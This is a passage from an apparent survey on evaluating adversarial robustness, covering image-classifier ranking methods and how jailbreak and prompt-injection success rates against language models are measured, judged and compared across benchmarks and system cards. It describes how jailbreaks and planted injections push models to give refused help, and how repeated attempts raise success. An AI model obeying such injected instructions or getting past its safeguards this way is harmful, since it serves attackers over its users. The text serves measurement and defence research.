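Scionis and colleagues ran the broadest test of how rankings depend on the budget and the norm. They attacked 1,000 images on each of 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, mostly from RobustBench, under the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. For each norm, they used their own ensemble of minimum-norm attacks in three sizes of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. The larger sizes extend the smaller ones, so an evaluator can resume a run instead of starting again.

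They also ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and ranked the models at each to see how much the budget affects the ranking. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places.

Some of this movement is probably noise. At very large budgets most scores are close to zero, so a few images can move a model several places. Ranks can be equally uncertain at the standard budget of 8/255. Under the largest ensemble, models C4 and C19 had robust accuracies of 67.9% and 67.8%, a difference of one image in 1,000.

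Changes between norms are too large for that explanation. The next table ranks five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models by their mean minimal distance under each norm:

| Model | Norms in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13th | 14th | 16th | 1st |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | 16th |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2nd | 3rd | 7th | 15th |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5th | 2nd | 1st | 12th |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1st | 18th | 18th | 18th |

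C6 ranks first under ℓ∞ but 14th under ℓ1. At the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy is 66.7%, compared with 35.7% for C8. At an ℓ1 budget of 12, C6 has 7.8% and C8 has 51.7%. Someone who picked C6 from an ℓ∞ leaderboard would have a model with almost no resistance to attacks that make large changes to a few pixels.

The budget also matters under ℓ2. At the standard budget of 0.5, C6 and C8 are nearly equal, at 62.7% and 62.2%. But C8 has a much larger mean distance, so it must be clearly more robust at other budgets.

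Training on several norms did not make C9 strong under all of them, as it ranked only 15th under ℓ∞. The ImageNet models ranked more consistently across norms. Three of them, all from one earlier study and trained against ℓ∞ changes, were in the top four under every norm.

Risse and colleagues had found a smaller reversal between norms, which also shows that the training norm doesn't reliably predict which network is more robust. They compared two networks, one trained with a margin penalty for ℓ2 changes and the other trained for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes together. The ℓ2-trained network was more robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 but less robust at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the budget it was trained for.

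### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) as a way to rank models without choosing a budget. They first construct an imaginary best model, the defence frontier. For each image, the frontier takes the largest minimal distance that any model in the pool achieves. A model's DOI is the area under its robustness curve divided by the area under the frontier's curve. Since the area under such a curve equals the mean distance, the index can also be written as

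$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\sum_i d_i(f)}{\sum_i \max_{g\in M} d_i(g)},$$

where dᵢ(f) is the distance that the attacks found for model f on image i, and M is the pool of models.

The ten-image example from the section on minimal distances shows the calculation. If both lists give the images in the same order, the larger distances are 0, 2, 9, 9, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, so the frontier's mean is 11.0. Model A's mean is 8.4 and model B's is 9.5. Dividing each by 11.0 gives scores of 0.76 for A and 0.86 for B. Neither reaches 1, because each model is more robust than the other on some images. C6, the leader under ℓ∞, also falls short of 1 for this reason, with a score of 0.877.

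The DOI has the same denominator for every model, so it always ranks models in the same order as their mean distance. It therefore shares the mean's weaknesses. It weights all budgets equally, and it ranks B above A although A is far more robust at 8/255. In a milder example from the published results, C6 has the highest DOI under ℓ∞, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 1.2 points below C4's. Scionis and colleagues advise practitioners to consider which part of the curve matters for their use.

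A model's score depends on which other models are in the pool. Adding a third model with a distance of 22 on every image would lower A's score to 0.38 and B's to 0.43, although neither model had changed and B would still be ahead. Scionis and colleagues have released a fixed reference pool to keep scores comparable. Scores for different norms are not comparable, because each norm has its own frontier. The competitiveness ratio, which compares a model with specialists, also depends on its reference models.

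The ensembles contain only white-box, gradient-based attacks, which can greatly overestimate the distances for a model with masked gradients. This raises that model's score and, through the frontier, lowers the other models' scores. It would be sensible to add a black-box attack such as Square Attack before trusting a surprising new top-ranked model.

Rankings by DOI changed little with attack effort. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the order was identical at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes. This suggests that the smallest ensemble is often enough for a first ranking, though all three ensembles miss the same kinds of adversarial examples.

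### Rejecting a weaker model early

An evaluator often wants to know only whether a new model beats an established one. Scionis and colleagues describe how to answer this without always running the full attack:

1. Take the established model's robustness curve from the 12,000-pass ensemble.
2. Attack the new model with the 4,000-pass ensemble, on the same images and under the same norm.
3. If the new model's curve is below the established one at every budget, reject the new model.
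4. If the curves touch or cross, or the new model is ahead, resume the attack and compare again at 8,000 and 12,000 passes.

Further passes can only lower the new model's curve. In the earlier ℓ∞ example comparing C9 with C6, stopping after 4,000 passes per image instead of 12,000 saves eight million passes on 1,000 images. The rule cannot be used to accept a model early, because a lead after 4,000 passes may disappear by 12,000.

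The comparison has to use the curves or the mean distances rather than the DOI, because the DOI can rise as the attack gets stronger. Under ℓ0, C9's DOI rose from 60.8% at 4,000 passes to 64.6% at 12,000 because the additional passes lowered the frontier by a larger proportion than they lowered C9's mean distance. A small gap between two curves also needs a paired test, since the rule doesn't account for sampling error.

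### A worked comparison

A full report on models X and Y might begin with the conditions of the comparison. Both models take 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 images, and the attack limits apply to pixel values from 0 to 1 before any normalisation. Both are tested on the same 1,000 images with the same 12,000-pass attack ensembles. Doubling the passes lowers each score by at most 0.2 points, and Square Attack finds no further errors. Only X was trained on extra photographs, 500,000 in total.

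The results follow, with the number of images on which only one model is correct:

| Test | X | Y | Only X correct | Only Y correct | Difference, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.0% | 86.0% | 70 | 20 | +5.0 ± 1.8 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 77.0% | 74.5% | 55 | 30 | +2.5 ± 1.8 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 62.0% | 59.0% | 60 | 30 | +3.0 ± 1.9 |
| ℓ∞, 12/255 | 38.0% | 43.0% | 40 | 90 | −5.0 ± 2.2 |
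| ℓ2, 0.5 | 58.0% | 64.0% | 50 | 110 | −6.0 ± 2.5 |

All five differences remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. This is enough evidence to conclude that X is more robust to ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and 8/255, and that Y is more robust to ℓ∞ changes of 12/255 and to ℓ2 changes of 0.5. It is not enough to conclude that X's training method is better, because X had more data. If the threat model fixes an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, X is the better choice. If the attacker might use either norm, the report should leave X and Y unranked.

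More generally, an evaluator should not give a single ranking when:

- the robustness curves cross within the range of budgets that an attacker might use
- the order changes between norms or kinds of attack that the threat model allows
- the paired interval for the difference includes zero, in which case the models should share a rank
- one model is better on unmodified inputs and the other under attack, and nobody can say how common attacks will be
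- the scores come from separate studies with different images, attacks or preprocessing, and nobody can rerun them
- one model shows signs of gradient masking, or its score is still falling as the attack gets stronger.

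## Measuring the vulnerability of language models

The robust accuracy of an image classifier depends on a norm, a perturbation budget and a correct label for each image. None of these has a direct equivalent for a language model, a network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

A pixel can be made slightly lighter, but text is discrete, so a small step along the gradient does not normally lead to another piece of text. No norm identifies which changes are harmless. Changing one letter turns "The payment is not due" into "The payment is now due", which reverses the meaning, while "You owe nothing yet" shares no words with the first sentence but means much the same. In many attacks the attacker also writes the whole input, so there is no original to stay close to.

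Failure is also harder to define. A program can check whether a predicted label is correct, but a language model gives an open-ended answer, and somebody has to judge whether it is a failure.

Most measurements concern one of two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to provide help its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in material, such as a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. For both, researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attack goals or attempts that count as successful under stated rules.

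### The parts of an attack success rate

An attack success rate has five parts, and a change in any of them can alter the number:

- the goals, usually a fixed list of harmful requests
- the attacker's knowledge, skill and resources
- the number of attempts at each goal, and the rule for combining them
- the target system, which includes the model, its settings and any filters around it
- the judge, a person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success

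With n goals and k attempts at each, one common version is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j\le k}J(r_{ij}),$$

where r_ij is the response to attempt j at goal i, and J is 1 if the judge counts it as a success and 0 if not. As in the formula for robust error, the maximum means that one success is enough. Other studies count the share of attempts that succeed. If exactly one of ten attempts succeeds at every goal, the success rate is 100% by goals and 10% by attempts.

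The requests used to test models also need checking. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 requests that an earlier study had used as violations of AI companies' rules. Models in that study had complied with 31% to 52% of these requests without any attack. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

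### What HarmBench and StrongREJECT fix

Two benchmarks from 2024 standardise some of the five parts. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier work. They also showed that the number of tokens the model may generate, an apparently minor setting, could change the success rate by up to 30% when the judge only searched for certain phrases.

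HarmBench fixes the length of the model's response at 512 tokens. The model always picks the most likely next token, so the same input gives the same response. The benchmark has 510 harmful behaviours, 100 for development and 410 for the final test, and developers may not tune an attack or a defence on the test set. A classifier judges whether each response carries out the harmful behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues tested candidate classifiers on responses that often cause mistakes, such as one that begins with a refusal and then complies, or one that carries out a different harmful request.

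The benchmark does not fix the attacker or the number of attempts, because it is meant to compare attacks as well as defences. In tests of 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, none was uniformly effective. Fixing the model's choice of tokens makes results repeatable, but the benchmark then cannot measure how often a deployed system whose responses vary will fail when someone repeats a request.

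*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced StrongREJECT, a benchmark with a fixed set of 313 requests and a fixed judge. Someone with internet access could answer any of the requests within an hour, so responses are easy to check. Souly and colleagues also removed duplicates, which are common in other sets. In AdvBench, which is widely used, 24 of the 520 requests are for essentially the same instructions.

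The judge is a language model that first decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A response that does not refuse and is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625. The average score measures how much useful help an attacker gets, so a score of 30% does not mean that 30% of the attacks succeeded.

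Souly and colleagues compared several judges with the median ratings of five people on 1,361 responses. The table shows how far each judge's average score was from the human average on a scale from 0 to 1, and how well its ranking of 17 jailbreak methods matched the human ranking:

| Judge | Average bias | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a rating scale | +0.208 | 0.16 |
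| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, prompted model | +0.012 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.023 | 0.90 |

Searching for refusal phrases overstated success by almost half the scale and tended to rank the methods in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues attribute much of this to the fact that jailbreaks often make the model less capable while stopping it from refusing. When they tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4, the responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

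These results come from the developers of one of the judges, but a later comparison supports them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judging methods that all use the same underlying model. StrongREJECT agreed well with human labels on both datasets. JADES, which splits each request into smaller criteria and scores them separately, agreed with them even more closely.

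### Why many published rates are not comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability, like the survival rate in a medical trial. The threat model has to define this probability by specifying what counts as success, which goals the attacker is likely to have and what conditions the attacker works under. Two rates can be compared if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate measures its own probability accurately. The researchers argue that many published comparisons fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

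One of their examples is a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new attack on a version of Meta's Llama 2, against 31% for an older one. The researchers collected 392 responses per goal for the new attack and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, but they collected only one per goal for the older attack. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. The older attack may well be worse, but we cannot conclude that from these success rates.

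Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the study with 100 requests. The new attack varied the settings that control how random the model's responses are, and its developers believed that some settings made the model more vulnerable. With one response per request, the success rate stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. With the best of 49 responses, it rose as randomness increased. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests, but on others it raised the chance from almost zero to a small value, which adds up over 49 responses.

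They also tested a much simpler baseline, submitting each of the 160 requests mentioned earlier 50 times without any jailbreak. This gave a success rate of 83% on another Llama 2 model. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had reached 88% with about 50 tries. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two figures come from different judges and some of the requests are hardly harmful. Even so, anyone who claims success for a new jailbreak after many attempts should first show that it works better than repeating the request without a jailbreak.

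### The effect of repeated attempts

If every attempt at every goal has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts per goal give a success rate of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But a 1% rate can also arise because 1% of goals always succeed and the rest never do, and then further attempts change nothing. In general, if attempts at goal i are independent and each succeeds with probability pᵢ, the expected rate is

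$$\mathrm{ASR}_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big].$$

The table shows three cases with the same rate on the first attempt:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% for a tenth of the goals, zero for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 100% for 1% of the goals, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

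For a given average success rate per attempt, the success rate after many independent attempts is highest when all goals are equally difficult. The first row is therefore an upper bound, and the true rate can be far below it.

In a prompt-injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had had the same, independent chance of success, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been about 38% and 99%. The measured rates were lower evidently because some of the attacker's goals were much harder than others, although attempts may also have been correlated.

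An attack success rate should therefore be reported with the number of attempts per goal, and preferably for several such numbers. The count of successes for each goal is even more useful, because it shows whether successes are spread across many goals or concentrated on a few. Making more attempts at each goal is not a substitute for testing more goals. With 100 goals and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points however many times the attacker tries each goal, provided the goals are a random sample of those that matter.

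### What a rate of zero can show

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a test with no successful attacks should change someone's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful responses at a rate of either 1% or 0.5%. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful response, the odds in favour of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

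A tester needs about 460 prompts to lower the odds tenfold in the first case and 4,600 in the second. Finding no failures on ordinary benchmarks can therefore be good evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about very rare ones. The calculation assumes that prompts are independent and resemble those in real use, which may not be true of attackers' prompts.

A better attack can provide stronger evidence about a model's safety than a longer list of prompts. Kaur describes a testing procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the procedure succeeded against 85% of safe models instead, the same failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A high success rate on vulnerable models is therefore not enough to make an attack a good test.

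### Correcting for the judge

A judge can miss real successes and raise false alarms. If α is the true success rate, the expected observed rate is

$$\text{observed}=T\alpha+F(1-\alpha),$$

where T is the share of true successes that the judge detects and F is the share of other responses that it wrongly counts. Take a true rate of 2%, a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. Among 1,000 responses there are 20 true successes, of which the judge finds 18, and 980 other responses, of which it wrongly counts about 29. The observed rate is 4.7%, more than twice the true one.

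Solving for α gives the correction:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{observed}-F}{T-F}=\frac{0.0474-0.03}{0.90-0.03}=0.02.$$

The correction needs accurate values of T and F, particularly when attacks rarely succeed. If the false-alarm rate were really 4%, the corrected rate would be 0.9%, and at 5% it would be negative. A false-alarm rate of 3% estimated from 1,000 hand-labelled harmless responses has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, which alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 0.6 points.

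False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If they were independent, a judge with a 3% false-alarm rate would record at least one success in 100 attempts on 95% of goals, even against a model that never failed. The effect should be smaller than this because a judge probably repeats its mistakes on similar responses. People should still check the apparent successes from any test with many attempts.

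Two models need separate corrections if the judge's true positive rate (T) or false positive rate (F) differs between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The observed rates are 46% and 60% because T and F are 76% and 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found such differences in practice. They applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses, half from a Llama 2 model and half from a Llama 3 model, all under the same attack. The observed rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Six judges put the models within a point of each other, but the other two disagreed about which was more vulnerable:

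| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The errors had different causes. The HarmBench classifier detected 17 of the 22 successes that the annotator had marked for Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 for Llama 3, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews. The moderation service had a false-alarm rate of 2.2% for Llama 2 and 6.9% for Llama 3, because it often flagged Llama 3's refusals, many of which mentioned weapons. Only the difference between the models measured with the moderation service remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so a significance test would have supported the conclusion that the false alarms produced.

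The human labels come from one person, who sometimes couldn't check whether a claim was false. Some disagreements also come from different definitions of harm. One judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, while another counts only answers that could plausibly hurt someone. No correction formula can determine which definition is right. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

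Large differences were more reliable. All eight judges scored a second attack as more successful than the first, by 58 to 91 points.

### Measuring the attacker's cost

A success rate does not measure how much effort the attacker needed. Researchers can instead fix a level of success and measure the effort needed to reach it, much as minimal adversarial distance fixes the outcome and measures the size of the change. The result is again an upper bound on what is required, because a more skilled attacker might need less effort.

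The number of queries is the easiest measure of an attacker's effort to record, and it matters for services that limit or monitor use. Compute is a better measure when attackers have their own copy of the model, but a query to a large model takes more computation than one to a small model, so the two measures can rank models differently. Expert hours include the work of inventing an attack, which the other two measures omit.

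The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the best-known figures for how many hours an expert needs to jailbreak a model. The institute, a government body, tries to find a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of malicious requests. It measured how long an expert needed to find one for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The first system took 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness worked. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

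That is strong evidence that the second system was harder for these experts to break, but weaker evidence for the exact factor of 40, because the time to a first success depends on the expert's experience and luck, and the comparison covers only two systems. The institute expects a novice to take far longer. But once an expert has published a universal jailbreak, others can use it with little effort until the developer blocks it.

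The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The time needed to find them varied widely between companies, and for the same model it was much shorter for requests outside biology. A measurement for one kind of misuse therefore should not be used to describe the whole system.

### Model size and time to reason

Larger models are sometimes more robust, but the effect depends on the task and the model family. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues (2024) trained language models of different sizes, none with safety training, to classify text. On film reviews, an attack had a median success rate of almost 100% against a Pythia model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% against one with 12 billion. Size made no apparent difference on another task, WordLength, and generally made less difference in the Qwen2.5 family.

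Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute across models, sizes and attacks. Attacks needed more steps to reach a given success rate on larger Pythia models, but a similar number on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. To compare sizes fairly, Howe and colleagues divided the attack's compute by the compute originally used to train the model.

Among chat models, size and general ability are poor predictors of resistance to attack. Mazeika and colleagues found that robustness was independent of size. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the difference between models to how much effort companies put into safeguards. These differences could easily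 hide an effect of size like the one in Howe and colleagues' film-review experiment, where none of the models had safeguards.

Models can also use extra computation when they answer. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before their final response, and the amount of reasoning is adjustable. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without training them against the attacks being tested. The success rate fell for a variety of attacks and in many cases approached zero. They also report important cases where more reasoning did not help.

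*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests an explanation for the mixed results. In tests on models that take both images and text, extra reasoning greatly improved robustness only if the model was already fairly robust. The paper proposes that reasoning helps a model follow its safety instructions on inputs that resemble its training data, so training on attacked inputs makes later reasoning more useful. An attack success rate needs to be reported with the model's reasoning setting, since two settings of the same model are effectively two target systems.

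### The system cards of 2026

Companies publish test results for new models in reports called system cards. Many cards give attack success rates, but a change in the test can easily be mistaken for a change in the model.

The measured success rate of attacks depends partly on safeguards. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser assistant against an automated attacker, which succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. VentureBeat reports that in the May 2026 system card for the later Claude Opus 4.8, the success rate per attempt against a browser agent was 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The two tests may have used different attacks and tasks, so the rise from 8.0% to 31.5% does not show that the newer model is weaker. In the later card, the rate without safeguards was 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with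 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

The setting in which the model works can matter even more. VentureBeat also reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, prompt injections failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, injections succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

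One of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them from an attacker model that was not used in training. On the cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a separate post by OpenAI. According to the card, the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. As an extreme case, suppose that two equally robust models each fail on a random 5% of prompts. If a tester keeps only the prompts that defeated the older model, it scores 0% on them and the newer one scores 95%. Static test sets also underestimate how often adaptive attackers would succeed.

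In a second test, the attacker can respond to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt within a budget. Astra improved on earlier models here too. Both tests measure the model without the filters that protect the deployed system.

OpenAI reports that average resistance to prompt injection in its internal test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so attack success fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. In an external test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%. With a 0.21% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be about 3%, so the number of attempts probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Gray Swan's attacks may have been harder to resist.

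This external test comes closest to allowing a comparison between companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, contains similar figures for indirect prompt injection within 15 attempts, which Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes:

| Model | Anthropic's card, July 2026 | OpenAI's card, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
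| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | not included |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not included | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has different rates in the two cards, so the tests must have differed, perhaps in the attacks, the safeguards or the version of the model. OpenAI's test used 1,810 selected attacks and a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. According to OpenAI's card, figures for older models may come from later versions of those models.

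Comparing Opus 5 and Astra through Sol does not give a reliable ranking, because a model's advantage over Sol may be larger on one set of attacks than on another. Opus 5 has a tenth of Sol's rate in one card, and Astra has almost a third of Sol's rate in the other, which suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant. A sound ranking would require testing both models on the same attacks, with the same number of attempts and the same safeguard setting, either on or off. These figures also do not measure the vulnerability of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September.

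### Simple tests and realistic tests

Some researchers think the field should begin with easier problems. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that progress was slow even on the simple, clearly defined problem of small changes to images. They argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, prevent and evaluate, which makes progress difficult even to recognise.

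Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, propose studying smaller problems with clear criteria for success. For instance, a tester could put a random code word in a model's instructions and count how often an attacker extracts it exactly. A program can check the result, which removes almost all judge error. They also want researchers to favour open models and shared leaderboards over record-high success rates against commercial systems, which outsiders cannot reproduce reliably. They present this approach as a complement to broader safety assessments.

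The main objection to simple test problems is that a model can do well on them and still be unsafe in use. In the tests of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the coding environment alone would have suggested that prompt injections never work. Realistic tests also include filters, monitoring and skilled human attackers, all of which affect what happens after release. But these tests are expensive, and testers often have to keep the details secret, so other researchers cannot easily check the results.

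The choice of test depends on the claim it needs to support. Someone who wants to know whether a training method improves robustness needs a fixed target, a reliable judge and equal attacker effort, and a simple test can provide all three. A company deciding whether to release a system needs that system tested with its actual safeguards, by people with the time and freedom to try new attacks.

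## What bounded-perturbation scores leave out

Suppose somebody proved that a classifier had 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. No change of up to 8/255 per pixel value would then alter any of its answers on the test set. But even this perfect score would not establish any of the things people usually want from a robust model: that attackers cannot fool it, that its answers match what people see, and that its mistakes do little harm.

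### Attackers who ignore the budget

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for real attacks that require changes too small for people to notice, and found no compelling case. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture, because viewers don't mind. A spammer can draw an image from scratch. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down.

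They sort attackers by what they may submit, from the most restricted to the least:

- an image that people cannot tell apart from a given one
- any version of a given image that keeps its content
- any input that does not look suspicious
- any input with the required content, such as working malware
- any input at all

An ℓp budget comes closest to the first of these, but still matches it poorly. Shifting an image by one pixel is hard to notice, yet for most images it is a large change in every ℓp norm.

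Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had held up well under ℓ∞ attacks. They changed only background pixels more than two pixels from the digit's strokes, which left the digits readable but reduced accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused misclassification, after a median of six tries and without access to the weights.

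An attacker may not need to perturb an image at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training makes this easier when it lowers accuracy on unmodified images. An attacker would need about 8 random images per mistake against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 21 against an ordinarily trained one.

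Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with his co-authors about how to weigh such errors. He argues that security also depends on whether an attacker can find errors easily and repeat them. In an undefended network, a single gradient step finds an error for most images, even though such errors fill a negligible part of the input space. He would choose between ordinary and robust accuracy by estimating how often attackers will be present. In the PRBench results for CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 11.0 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 46.3 points. If all errors are equally harmful, adversarial training is worthwhile when attacks make up more than 11.0/(11.0 + 46.3), or about 19%, of inputs.

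The best general defence of the bounded test is that a model must pass it to resist a stronger attacker. This holds if the attacker can make every change within the budget, starting from the same images, and if none of those changes alters the correct label. Any failure in the bounded test is then also a failure against the stronger attacker, so a model with 40% robust accuracy cannot do better than 40% against someone who can also crop the image. A low score is therefore good grounds for rejecting a model, but a high score is much weaker grounds for accepting one, as the MNIST network's score of 0% against background changes shows.

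An attacker can have less control than a bounded-perturbation test assumes. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign cannot set each pixel of the camera's image separately, so a model that fails the test might still withstand the stickers.

The test can also be defended as basic research. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small ℓp changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, because an image very close to a labelled one should have the same label. Goodfellow and colleagues hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems, but Gilmer and colleagues found that the best solutions mostly optimise the metric directly and do not seem to carry over.

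### Changes that alter the correct label

Robust accuracy compares the prediction for a perturbed image with the label of the original. If the perturbation budget lets an attacker turn a 3 into a 5, the model must still answer "3" to count as robust. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) use the term invariance-based adversarial example for an input whose correct label has changed while the model's prediction has stayed the same. A classifier that always gives the same answer is the extreme case of this failure. Rounding pixels to black or white gives high ℓ∞ robustness on MNIST but causes a milder form of the same problem. Jacobsen and colleagues show a one and a four that look completely different to people but become identical after rounding.

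Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested how often this happens. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted training digits from other classes, picked the closest one, and changed the original to resemble it within the budget. One of the researchers also edited 50 random test digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the images, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

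| Permitted change | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | not reported |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They ran these images through a network proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. On the program-generated images at that budget, the network's predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, its predictions matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but for many images it guarantees that the prediction stays the same even though the correct label has changed.

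Robust training made this failure more common. When perturbations within a budget of 0.3 changed the label people gave an image, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time and a PGD-trained network never did. These percentages come from few images, but Tramèr and colleagues also found that agreement fell steadily as they trained networks against larger ℓ∞ budgets. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than undefended ones did.

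An obvious reply is to choose a smaller budget. The MNIST budgets are about ten times the 8/255 normally used for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, but this did not settle whether 8/255 was small enough.

### A ceiling below 100%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked why CIFAR-10 networks were still stuck at about 71% robust accuracy. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss with

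$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

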